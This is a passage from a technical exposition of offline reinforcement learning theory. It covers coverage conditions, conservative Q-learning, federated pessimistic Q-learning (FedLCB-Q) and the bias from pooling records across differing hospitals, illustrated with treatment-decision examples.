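$$J(\pi^\star) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \mathrm{Dec}_\eta + \eta\,\mathrm{Est}.$$

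Here $\mathrm{Est}$ is the largest squared average Bellman error under the optimal policy's occupancy among functions still in the set. $\mathrm{Dec}_\eta$ measures how badly the best available decision can turn out across all environments whose optimal Q-function is in the set. It gives a discount to environments whose own optimal policy would reveal a disagreement with the set, and $\eta$ controls the size of the discount.

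For example, two candidates for $Q^\star$ might remain in a choice among three treatments. One gives treatment $x$ a value of 1 and $y$ a value of 0, and the other reverses these values. Both give $z$ a value of 0.99. Choosing the candidate with the lowest optimal value leads to $x$ or $y$, which may be worth 0. The rule of Liu, Snyder and Wei picks $z$, which is suboptimal under both candidates, but only by 0.01.

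Each of three conditions bounds the decision term. The first is a gap of $\Delta$ in $Q^\star$, which with a suitable $\eta$ limits the total loss to at most $2H\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}}/\Delta$. Unlike the 2022 algorithm, this one can run without knowing the gap and without any trials, although the bound then grows like $1/\Delta^2$. The second condition, for continuous actions, is that the value falls off at some minimum rate away from the best action. A drug whose benefit drops with the square of the distance from the ideal dose meets this condition, but the loss then shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. The third is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The number of records needed then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work by Uehara, Kallus and colleagues. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the new bound counts the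 penalty as part of the objective and the earlier one measured plain reward.

The estimation term has three alternative conditions, and any of them can be combined with any condition on the decision term. The first two, completeness and a class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio, are familiar. The third is low Bellman rank, which means that the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is an inner product of two short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. Using this condition requires each sample to contain two independent transitions produced by the same randomly drawn policy, and the vectors of the policies drawn must cover that of the optimal policy. Multiplying the two transitions' Bellman errors then avoids the noise term, much as Baird's double sampling did, but with two patients under the same treatment rule instead of two outcomes for the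 same patient. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that dropping either requirement makes learning impossible with a polynomial number of samples.

The combination of completeness and a penalty yields a guarantee for conservative Q-learning. The method chooses

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(s) - f(s,a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(f - \hat{\mathcal{T}}f)^2\big],$$

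where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the records, $f(s)$ is the best value available in state $s$ after the penalty, and $\hat{\mathcal{T}}f$ is the one-step update estimated by regression. The first term is large when $f$ values untried actions above the recorded ones. It also makes the method pessimistic about the starting value. When the Bellman error on the records is small, $f(s,a)$ is about $r$ plus the next state's value, so

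$$f(s_1) \approx \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[r_h + f(s_h) - f(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The recorded rewards are fixed, so lowering the first term lowers $f(s_1)$. This step needs records from actual sequences of decisions, because the sum links each step's states to the next.

For a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{H^4}{\alpha^2}\Big(\frac{\lambda H^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{H\,C_{\pi^\star}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

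A small $\lambda$ lets $\hat f$ violate the Bellman equation, and a large one amplifies sampling noise. The best $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{n}$, and the loss then shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The bound holds for general function classes, but it compares the learned policy with the best penalised policy and grows like $1/\alpha^2$ as the penalty weakens. It therefore gives no guarantee for a hospital that wants to depart freely from current practice.

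### Tournaments between two candidates

All of these methods ask for something beyond $Q^\star$ or $Q^\pi$: a density ratio, a gap, a penalty or completeness. Xie and Jiang's *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* asks for better data instead. Its algorithm compares candidates two at a time. For $f_1$ and $f_2$ it does the following:

1. Round the values of both functions to a grid, and group all state-action pairs on which both rounded values agree. With values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1 there are about 2,600 groups at most, however many states there are.
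2. Estimate the one-step update of $f_1$ by its average within each group.
3. Score $f_1$ by its mean squared distance from these averages, and do the same for $f_2$.

A candidate's final score is its worst against any opponent, and the lowest score wins.

Averaging within groups never increases the largest difference between two functions. An update followed by averaging therefore multiplies that difference by at most $\gamma$, so only one function is left unchanged by the two steps. If one of the two candidates is the true Q-function, it is constant on the groups, up to rounding, so it must be the unchanged function. Any other candidate scores above zero when compared with the true one. This argument fails for the linear class in the two-state example because its regression could enlarge differences.

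A score is an average over the records, and turning it into a bound on the value error requires coverage in an aggregated process, not the original one. The aggregated process treats each group as a single state and averages the transitions of its members. The example of Foster and colleagues has good coverage in the original process and none in the aggregated one. Each of its two candidate functions gives all the intermediate states the same value, so planted and unplanted states fall into one group. In the aggregated process, a patient reaches Z from that group with probability 3/8, although no policy can reach Z in the original process and no record starts there. Jia and colleagues later showed that coverage in the aggregated process determines how much data is needed to evaluate a policy with realizability alone.

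Xie and Jiang guarantee it by requiring, among other things, that $P(s'\mid s,a) \le C\,d^D(s')$ for every transition. Averaging transitions preserves this bound. The condition is much stronger than all-policy coverage. If transitions are deterministic and lead to a million different states, at least one of those states has data weight at most one in a million, so $C$ is at least a million. Liu, Snyder and Wei summarize this as the only setting where $Q^\star$-realizability and coverage suffice without further structure.

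### Least-squares temporal differences

For linear functions $f = \phi^\top\theta$ there is another way out. Instead of repeating a regression, least-squares temporal differences (LSTDQ when applied to Q-functions) requires that the Bellman error, weighted by each feature in turn, average to zero over the records. This is a system of linear equations:

$$A\theta = b, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\phi(s',\pi))^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi(s,a)\,r].$$

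If $Q^\pi$ is linear in the features it solves the system, and if $A$ is invertible it is the only solution.

In the two-state example, where the features are 1 and 2, the matrix is a single number:

$$A = \tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot(1-2\gamma) + \tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot(2-2\gamma) = 2.5 - 3\gamma.$$

All rewards are zero, so $b = 0$ and the solution is $\theta = 0$, which is correct. This holds even at $\gamma = 0.95$, where $A = -0.35$ and fitted evaluation multiplied its error by 1.14 in every round. The method fails only at $\gamma = 5/6$, where $A = 0$, but it is sensitive to estimation error near that point. At $\gamma = 0.83$, $A = 0.01$, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate of $b$ shifts $\theta$ by 1.

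This is again a weight-function method, with weights that are linear in the features. It doesn't need the true density ratio, because when $A$ is invertible, other weights can take its place. Suppose the process starts in state 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$. The true ratios are 0.1 for state 1 and 1.9 for state 2. The weights −0.14 and −0.29 give the same average Bellman error as the true ratios for every function in the class, even though they are negative and so can't be a ratio of two distributions.

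Coverage and realizability together do not imply that $A$ is invertible. At $\gamma = 5/6$ the two-state example has both, but $A$ is singular. Requiring invertibility excludes the example by Amortila, Jiang and Xie in which unlimited data were useless. The feature there was 0.8 in the recorded state and 1 in the next, so $A = 0.8\,(0.8 - 0.8\times 1) = 0$. Unlike most assumptions in this field, invertibility can be checked, because $A$ can be estimated from the records. The method evaluates one policy at a time, so choosing among many policies requires an invertible matrix and a linear Q-function for each.

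### Choosing between two Q-functions

In practice, people train several networks with different settings and must decide which Q-function to trust. The squared Bellman error on held-out records is not enough to choose between them, because it contains the same noise term as before.

Selecting the true Q-function from two candidates is no easier than learning. An algorithm that always selects correctly can learn from any class of two functions, and the class in Foster and colleagues' lower bound has two, so coverage is not enough for selection either. Conversely, a reliable test between two candidates is enough to learn from any finite class, because it can be run on every pair. Xie and Jiang's algorithm works this way.

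Least-squares temporal differences provides one such test if we use the two candidates as the features. We can apply it to $Q^\pi$ and the poor guess $f$, the pair on which fitted evaluation got stuck. Over the toy records, the Bellman error of $f$ averages −0.64 when weighted by the values of $Q^\pi$ and −0.39 when weighted by the values of $f$. Both averages are zero for $Q^\pi$, so the test selects $Q^\pi$. In Foster and colleagues' example, both averages are also zero for the wrong function, because the matrix is not invertible.

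## Pooled coverage when all agents share one environment

Every positive result so far requires records that cover at least one good policy. The records of a single hospital often fail even this requirement, because doctors have habits. In the toy shock problem, suppose the doctors add the drug in a fraction $p$ of unstable hours. The occupancy of (unstable, add) in their records is then $0.5p/(1+p)$, and the concentrability coefficient of the policy that always adds the drug is

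$$\frac{0.25}{0.5p/(1+p)} = \frac{1+p}{2p}.$$

At $p = 1/4$ this is 2.5, as before. At $p = 1/100$ it is 50.5, so the hospital needs about 20 times as many records for the same guarantee. At $p = 0$ no number of records is enough.

In the extreme case, a doctor always makes the same decision in the same state. Suppose this doctor's records cover a deterministic optimal policy. They must then contain the optimal action in every starting state, and since the doctor takes only one action there, it must be the optimal one. The patients move on to the same states as under the optimal policy, where the same argument applies. So the doctor was already following the optimal policy, which leaves nothing to improve. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about coefficients close to 1, for which it may be enough to imitate the recorded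 decisions. A hospital can use its own records to improve its practice only if its doctors sometimes departed from that practice.

In this literature, an agent is any holder of a set of records, such as a hospital, a doctor or a robot. Pooled coverage means that the average of the agents' data distributions covers the comparator policy, even if no single agent's data do. This can happen when agents act differently, for example when hospitals have different treatment habits.

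### Two incomplete records

Suppose each trajectory has two decisions. At the start, action $a$ gives reward 1 and action $a'$ gives reward 0, and both lead to state $g$. In $g$, action $b$ gives reward 1 and action $c$ gives reward 0. The best policy plays $a$ and then $b$, for a total reward of 2. Agent 1 always plays $a$ then $c$, and agent 2 always plays $a'$ then $b$, so each gets a total reward of 1. The table gives the occupancies at each step.

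| Step | State and action | Best policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | start, $a'$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $g$, $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $g$, $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Agent 1 never played $b$ and agent 2 never played $a$, so the best policy's coefficient is infinite on either agent's records alone. On the pooled records it is 2. The clipped coefficient, which caps occupancy at $1/S = 1/2$ for the $S = 2$ states, is 1.

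The pooled records are enough to find the best policy by working backwards. In agent 2's records, $b$ gives reward 1 at $g$, so $g$ has value 1. In agent 1's records, $a$ gives reward 1 and leads to $g$, so playing $a$ at the start has value 2. No agent played $a$ and then $b$, but both passed through $g$, and by the Markov property the reward for $b$ there does not depend on how an agent reached $g$.

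### Why the pool behaves like one policy's data

The example works because the average of several policies' occupancies in one environment is itself the occupancy of a policy. Let $d_h^m$ be the occupancy of agent $m$'s behaviour policy at step $h$, let there be $M$ agents with equally many records, and let $d_h^{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac1M\sum_m d_h^m$. Define the pooled policy by

$$\bar\pi_h(a\mid s) = \frac{d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s)},$$

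where $d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s)$ is the sum of $d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s,a)$ over actions. Its occupancy is exactly $d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}$, by induction over the steps:

1. All agents start from the same distribution of states, so the pooled policy and the average agree on the states at step 1.
2. If they agree on the states at step $h$, they also agree on the state-action pairs, by the definition of $\bar\pi_h$.
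3. The pooled policy then reaches state $s'$ at step $h+1$ with probability $\sum_{s,a}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s,a)$. Since $P_h$ is the same for every agent, this equals the average of the agents' own probabilities of reaching $s'$.

Only step 3 assumes a shared environment. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a general version that also covers infinite state spaces and behaviour that depends on a patient's history. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses the same construction to replace a sequence of learned policies with a single policy.

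The pooled policy averages the agents' policies, giving more weight at each state to agents who visit it more often. If 90% of one hospital's patients reach a certain state and always get the drug there, while 10% of another's reach it and never get the drug, the pooled policy gives the drug 90% of the time in that state. The pooled policy's value, however, is the simple average of the agents' values, because a policy's value is linear in its occupancy. In the two-agent example, the pooled policy flips a coin at both steps and earns 1 on average, as the agents do.

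The single-agent theory therefore applies to the pool with $d^{\mathrm{avg}}$ as the data distribution. The pool contains a fixed number of trajectories from each agent, so unlike data collected under the pooled policy, its trajectories are not identically distributed. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues for penalised value iteration doesn't require them to be. The agents don't need a common starting distribution either, because Chen and colleagues define the coefficient so that the recorded trajectories may start from a different distribution than the one used to judge the learned policy. Hospitals may therefore admit different mixes of patients, as long as patients in the same state respond to treatment in the same way everywhere.

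Laroche and colleagues warn that two policies with the same occupancy can still produce different trajectories. In the example, the coin-flipping policy would play $a$ then $b$ in a quarter of its trajectories, but the pool contains no such trajectory. Importance sampling with the pooled action probabilities would give such a trajectory a weight of 4, but because there are none, it estimates the value of the best policy as 0 instead of 2. Methods that imitate the recorded trajectories with the highest returns also have no basis for preferring $a$ at the start, because both actions belong to trajectories with a return of 1.

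### How the agents' coefficients combine

Woo and colleagues measure pooled coverage of the optimal policy by

$$C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}} = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s,a)}.$$

Let $C_m$ be the same coefficient for agent $m$'s records alone. At every pair, $d_h^m$ is at least $\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star},1/S\}/C_m$, where $1/C_m$ counts as zero if $C_m$ is infinite. Averaging this over the agents gives

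$$\frac{M}{C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}} \;\ge\; \sum_{m=1}^M\frac{1}{C_m}.$$

The number of records a pessimistic method needs is proportional to the coefficient, so $1/C_m$ measures how useful each of agent $m$'s records is. The inequality means that the pool is at least as useful as the sum of its parts. For three hospitals with coefficients of 3, 6 and infinity, the sum is $1/3 + 1/6 + 0 = 1/2$, so $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/3$ is at most 2. Each hospital therefore needs to contribute at most two thirds as many records as the hospital with a coefficient of 3 would need alone.

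Keeping only the best agent's term gives $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}} \le M\min_m C_m$. The pooled coefficient can be up to $M$ times the best agent's, but the pooled data also has $M$ times as many records, so apart from logarithms the error bound is never worse than the one for that agent alone. The inequality can hold with equality. Suppose one hospital in the toy problem always adds the drug and 99 others always wait. The average weight of (unstable, add) is $0.25/100$, so the unclipped coefficient for always adding is 100, compared with 1 for the first hospital. Apart from logarithms, the other 99 archives then leave the bound unchanged.

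In the two-agent example, by contrast, the sum on the right is zero and $M/C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is 2, so all of the pool's value comes from combining the records.

Pooling cannot cover a pair that no agent tried, because the pair's pooled frequency is still zero. If agent 2 had played $a'$ and then $c$, no agent would have played $b$, so the coefficient of the best policy would be infinite and the best covered policy would earn 1. A thousand hospitals that follow the same strict guideline have far more records than one hospital but no better coverage. If their doctors all add the drug in 1% of unstable hours, the coefficient is still 50.5, although having a thousand times as many records reduces the resulting error.

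### Learning together without sharing records

Hospitals often can't share patient records. In federated learning, each agent keeps its records and sends only summaries to a central server. FedLCB-Q, an algorithm by Woo and colleagues, applies this to pessimistic learning. It assumes finitely many states and actions and $M$ agents, each with $K$ trajectories of $H$ steps.

It is a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and moves one entry a little after every observed transition. All entries start at zero. Each agent goes through its trajectories once, and from time to time the server synchronises the tables. Between two synchronisations, agent $m$ updates its own table with

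$$Q_h^m(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_h^m(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + V_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

where $V$ is the table of state values that the server last sent out. The agents don't change $V$ between synchronisations.

The learning rate $\eta$ depends on how much data everyone has. Let $N$ be the number of visits that all agents together had made to the pair by the last synchronisation, let $n^m$ be agent $m$'s visits since then, including the current one, and let $n = \sum_m n^m$. Then

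$$\eta = \frac{M(H+1)}{N + M(H+1)\,n^m}.$$

When the server combines the tables, it gives agent $m$'s entry the weight

$$\alpha^m = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{N + M(H+1)\,n^m}{N + (H+1)\,n}.$$

This is importance averaging, which gives more weight to agents with more new data on the pair. The two formulas fit together. Multiplying out agent $m$'s updates shows that its entry is a weighted average in which the old value has weight $N$ and each of its new observations has weight $M(H+1)$. The server's weights then cancel the denominators, and the combined entry is

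$$\frac{N\,Q_h^{\mathrm{old}}(s,a) + (H+1)\sum(\text{new observations})}{N + (H+1)\,n},$$

where an observation is a value of $r + V_{h+1}(s')$. Each new observation has the same weight no matter which agent made it. A central computer that held all the new records and used the same $V$ would get the same result.

For example, suppose there are two agents, $H = 4$ and 30 earlier visits. Agent 1 sees the pair three times and agent 2 doesn't see it. Agent 1's learning rates are 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, so its updated entry gives the old value a weight of 1/2 and each new observation 1/6. The server weights agent 1 by 2/3 and agent 2 by 1/3, so the combined entry gives the old value a weight of 2/3 and each new observation 1/9. Equal averaging would have given each new observation only 1/12, because agent 2's unchanged entry would count as much as agent 1's.

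The server then subtracts the penalty

$$B_h(s,a) = \frac{(H+1)\,n}{N + (H+1)\,n}\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,H^4}{N+n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant times squared logarithms. The first factor is the share of the combined entry that comes from new observations. The old value already contains earlier penalties, so the server penalises only the new part. Woo and colleagues prove that the accumulated penalty always stays between one and two times the square root. Since $N+n$ counts the visits of all agents, one agent's data are enough to reduce the penalty for everyone. In the two-agent example, agent 1 working alone would have no evidence about $b$, but the server sees all of agent 2's visits and applies only a small penalty to it.

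Finally, the server sets each state's value to the larger of its previous value and the highest new entry for that state. With high probability, both are lower bounds on what the current policy earns, so it is safe to keep the larger one. The server then sends the tables and visit counts back to the agents.

### What the guarantee costs

Woo and colleagues prove that FedLCB-Q comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value if each agent has about

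$$\frac{H^7\,S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}}{M\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded transitions, ignoring logarithms. Up to constants, the bound arises as follows:

1. The server's value table is a lower bound on the learned policy's value, so the loss is at most the amount by which the table underestimates the optimal value.
2. Along the optimal policy's path, this amount grows at each step by the accumulated penalty, which is about $H^2/\sqrt{KM\,d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}(s,a)}$.
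3. By the definition of the coefficient, $d_h^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is at least $\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star},1/S\}/C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$. Averaging the penalty over the states that the optimal policy visits, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives at most $H^2\sqrt{2S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/(KM)}$.
4. Over $H$ steps the loss is of order $H^3\sqrt{S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/(KM)}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the number of trajectories $K$, and each trajectory has $H$ transitions.

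With $M$ agents, the number of records needed from each agent falls as $1/M$, as long as adding agents doesn't raise the coverage coefficient. No agent's own records need to have good coverage.

If all the data were pooled in one place, the lower bound of Li and colleagues would require about $H^4 S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/(M\varepsilon^2)$ transitions per agent, and their penalised value iteration achieves this. Woo and colleagues describe the rate of their FedLCB-Q algorithm as near-optimal up to powers of the horizon, but it is $H^3$ times the centralised rate. With 10 agents, 10 states, 20 steps, $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}=2$ and an allowed loss of 2 out of a possible 20, the centralised rate requires 4,000 trajectories per agent and the FedLCB-Q bound requires 32 million.

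Most of this gap comes from Q-learning, not from keeping the records separate. A single agent running pessimistic Q-learning with the same kind of penalty needs $H^6$, as Chen and colleagues confirm, and the federated version adds one more factor of $H$. For one agent, a more complicated method that reduces the variance of its updates reaches $H^4$, and Woo and colleagues suggest adapting it to the federated setting.

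The number of synchronisations is much smaller. The guarantee holds if the first synchronisation comes early enough and each interval is at most $1+2/H$ times as long as the one before. The intervals can grow because the learning rates fall as visits accumulate, so the local tables drift apart more slowly. Woo and colleagues propose starting with an interval of $H$ trajectories and lengthening it at the maximum rate, which takes on the order of $H$ rounds of synchronisation, up to logarithms. A fixed interval takes on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon$ rounds. In the example above, the growing schedule takes about 130 rounds and the fixed one about 200. If the allowed loss is 0.2, they take about 180 and 2,000. The longest fixed interval that the theorem allows also depends on $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$, which the agents don't know.

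This algorithm could not work with far fewer than $H$ rounds, because the agents hold $V$ fixed between synchronisations, so a reward at the last step takes $H$ rounds to affect the first decision. Chen and colleagues credit Salgia and Chi (2024) with a related lower bound for discounted problems in which each agent can sample any state and action from a simulator. If the agents run their own Q-learning updates between rounds, they need at least about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, up to logarithms, before adding agents reduces the error at all. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates biases every local table upwards, and averaging the tables removes noise but not this shared bias. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) proves that the number of rounds need not grow with the number of agents in problems that score a policy by its long-run average reward. In these problems, the samples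 needed per agent also fall in proportion to the number of agents.

If the agents can go through their records more than once, they can avoid the $H^3$ gap. The server can run penalised value iteration without seeing the records. Starting from the last step, it sends out $V_{h+1}$. For each state-action pair, every agent returns its number of visits and the sums of $V_{h+1}(s')$ and of its square. The totals are exactly what a single archive would give, and they determine the estimated update and its variance-based penalty. After $H$ rounds the server has the policy that the centralised algorithm would have found. The version of Li and colleagues also discards some records at random, which takes one more exchange of counts. In the example, each agent would send 1,200 numbers in total, compared with about 100,000 for FedLCB-Q. But FedLCB-Q uses each trajectory only once, so an agent doesn't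 have to store its records.

The same scheme works for linear function classes, because the regression uses the records only through sums of products of features and targets. Neither scheme is enough to protect patients' privacy, because if only one of a hospital's patients visited a state-action pair, the numbers the hospital sends about that pair describe that patient.

### Without pessimism, the pool must cover everything

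Earlier federated methods had no penalty and therefore needed much more coverage. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2023) reports that the previous analysis, by Khodadadian and colleagues in 2022, required every agent to visit every state-action pair. The paper proves that it is enough for the agents together to visit every pair. The number of samples each agent needs is then proportional to $1/(M\mu_{\mathrm{avg}})$, where $\mu_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is found by averaging the agents' weights on each pair and taking the smallest average.

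This result requires importance averaging. If the server weights all agents' tables equally, the bound has an extra factor equal to the largest ratio of one agent's visitation frequency on a state-action pair to the average frequency across agents. If only one agent ever visits some pair, which is when pooling helps coverage most, this ratio is $M$ and cancels the entire benefit of having $M$ agents.

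The table gives the finite-horizon versions, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | What the agents must jointly cover | Transitions per agent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Q-learning, 2023 | every state-action pair | $H^6/(M\mu_{\mathrm{avg}}\varepsilon^2)$ | $HM/\mu_{\mathrm{avg}}$ |
| FedLCB-Q, 2024 | pairs the optimal policy visits | $H^7SC^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/(M\varepsilon^2)$ | $H$ |
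| Penalised value iteration on one archive | pairs the optimal policy visits | $H^4SC^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}/(M\varepsilon^2)$ | none |

If state $g$ in the two-agent example has a third action that neither agent tries, $\mu_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is zero and the 2023 guarantee no longer applies, but $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is still 1. Hospital records will usually have such gaps, since doctors rarely try treatments they believe are harmful. If the agents visit all state-action pairs equally often, the 2023 bound is better. With $A$ actions, $1/\mu_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is then $SA$ and $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is at most $A$, so the FedLCB-Q bound can be larger by a factor of $H$.

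### Newer work and unreliable agents

In their November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues still cite FedLCB-Q as the result on federated offline learning. Most newer work on federated learning is online, so the agents choose what to try next. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation and Logarithmic Communication Cost* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026) extends this setting to linear function classes, with a communication cost that grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. Its guarantee doesn't need a coverage assumption because the agents can collect the data they lack.

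Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, come closer to the offline problem because each agent follows a fixed behaviour policy. They study what happens if some agents send false summaries, by mistake or on purpose. As in FedLCB-Q, the agents hold the value table fixed for a while and average their observations. The server then combines the results with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, and updates its table once. The method uses on the order of $\log(MT)/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, where $T$ is the number of samples per agent.

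No agent has to visit every state, but each state-action pair needs enough source agents, meaning agents who visit it. Let $M_{\min}$ be the smallest number of sources for any pair, let $\lambda$ be the smallest frequency with which a source visits its pair, and let $q$ be the largest fraction of corrupted agents among the sources of any pair. This fraction must be below one half. Ignoring logarithms, the error in the estimate of $Q^\star$ is at most of order

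$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M_{\min}\lambda T}} + \frac{q}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}\Big).$$

More agents reduce the first term but not the second, which shrinks only as each agent collects more data. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of order $q/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}\big)$.

The method has no pessimism, so every state-action pair needs sources, including pairs that no good policy visits. An individual agent may miss whole states, but it must try every action in the states it visits, which rules out a doctor who always treats the same condition the same way. The theorem also requires $M_{\min}$ to be at least $2\log(16TSA/\delta)$. With 10 states, 2 actions, a million samples per agent and $\delta = 0.05$, each pair needs at least 46 sources.

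Protection against bad data thus requires many agents to have tried the same state-action pairs, but pooling extends coverage most when their data overlap little. In the two-agent example, only one agent has data on each pair, so if agent 2 misreports the reward for $b$, agent 1's data cannot be used to correct it.

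## Pooled data from environments that differ

The results on pooling assumed that all agents share the same transitions and rewards. The proof that a single policy has the agents' average occupancy needs this assumption, and so does any regression that uses data from one hospital as evidence about patients in another. Data pooled across hospitals can easily violate it, because their patients may differ in ways that the recorded state leaves out.

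### Two groups with opposite responses

Suppose there is one decision per patient, and two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for treatment | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for no treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the doctors did | never treated | always treated |

The pooled records contain both actions equally often, so no policy has a concentrability coefficient above 2. The average reward is 0 for treatment and 0.5 for no treatment. A learner that ignores the groups therefore recommends no treatment to everyone, and more records only make it more confident in that recommendation. No treatment is right for B, but it gives each patient in A 0.5 less reward than treatment would.

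Pessimism doesn't help either. If the reward for treatment were 1 in B and 0 in A, the lower bound computed from the pooled records would be close to 1, and the learner would recommend treatment to everyone. Patients in A would then get a reward of 0, so the bound doesn't hold for them.

Adding the group to the state makes the rewards consistent again. But then the data contain no treated patients from A, so the coverage coefficient of treating A is infinite. The pool had good coverage only because the state left out the group.

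No other method can do better without an assumption that links the groups and so makes the records of B evidence about A. Consider a second world in which treatment has reward 0 in A and everything else is the same. Both worlds produce the same records, but the best action for A differs, and choosing the wrong one lowers the reward by 0.5 in each. By the two-environment argument used for the lower bounds, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.25 for patients in A in one of the two worlds. This holds even if the learner knows who belongs to which group and has unlimited data.

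### What a regression on pooled records learns

Let agent $i$ supply a share $\alpha_i$ of the records, with data distribution $d^i$, reward $R_i$ and transitions $P_i$, and let $\mathcal{T}_i^\pi$ be the one-step update in its environment. Among the pooled records of a pair $(s,a)$, the share that comes from agent $i$ is

$$w_i(s,a) = \frac{\alpha_i\,d^i(s,a)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,d^j(s,a)}.$$

A regression that predicts $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ from the state and action estimates the average outcome among these records. With unlimited data and a rich enough class, it learns

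$$(\bar{\mathcal{T}}^\pi f)(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s,a)\,(\mathcal{T}_i^\pi f)(s,a).$$

The weights do not depend on $f$, so this is the update of a single artificial process whose rewards and transitions at each pair are weighted averages of the agents' rewards and transitions. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a mixed dataset as one process, but gives each source a fixed weight. Fixed weights match the regression only if all sources have the same data distribution. Otherwise, the weights vary from pair to pair, and the artificial process depends on who treated whom.

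Pooling can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients. The first has mild cases, and 90% of its patients recover without a drug and 80% with it. The second has severe cases, and 30% recover without the drug and 20% with it. The drug is harmful in both. If the first hospital treats 90% of its patients and the second treats 10%, the pooled recovery rate is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ with the drug and $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$ without it. A learner with the pooled records recommends the drug to everyone, although a learner with either hospital's records alone would correctly recommend against it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

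How wrong can the pooled value be for one agent $k$?

1. Let $\bar Q$ be the Q-function of $\pi$ in the artificial process, so $\bar Q = \bar{\mathcal{T}}^\pi \bar Q$. Its Bellman error in agent $k$'s environment is $\bar{\mathcal{T}}^\pi\bar Q - \mathcal{T}_k^\pi\bar Q$, which is the weighted average of $\mathcal{T}_i^\pi\bar Q - \mathcal{T}_k^\pi\bar Q$ over the agents.
2. Each of these differences has a reward part, $R_i - R_k$, and a transition part. The transition part is at most $\gamma V_{\max} D(P_i,P_k)$ in size, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions over next states.
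3. The value-error identity in agent $k$'s environment then gives

$$|J_{\bar Q}(\pi) - J_k(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_k^\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\big(|R_i - R_k| + \gamma V_{\max}\,D(P_i,P_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $d_k^\pi$ is the occupancy of $\pi$ in agent $k$'s environment.

*Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (Luo, Gan and Cong, 2026) breaks the difference between two agents' optimal Q-functions into three parts: the difference in immediate reward, the effect of different transitions, and the difference in value carried over from the next state.

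In the toy shock problem, suppose the drug stabilises a patient with probability 0.75 in one hospital and 0.85 in another, and each hospital supplies half of the treated hours. The pooled rate is 0.80, which gives an estimated value of 3.81 for always adding the drug in the first hospital, where the true value is 3.75. The bound allows an error of 0.25. It is loose because it assumes the next state's value could change by 5, while stable and unstable patients differ by only about 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition difference of 0.01 at every state-action pair makes the bound 99 out of a possible 100.

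This bias doesn't shrink with more records, so whether to pool depends on how many records an agent already has. If each hospital has 20 treated hours, the first hospital's own estimate of its success rate has a typical error of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the pooled estimate. With 200 treated hours each, the errors are 0.03 and 0.05, so the hospital should use its own data. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) also separates the effect of a changed environment from the effect of coverage, for a learner that can collect new data as well. It treats old trajectories from a changed environment as biased in general.

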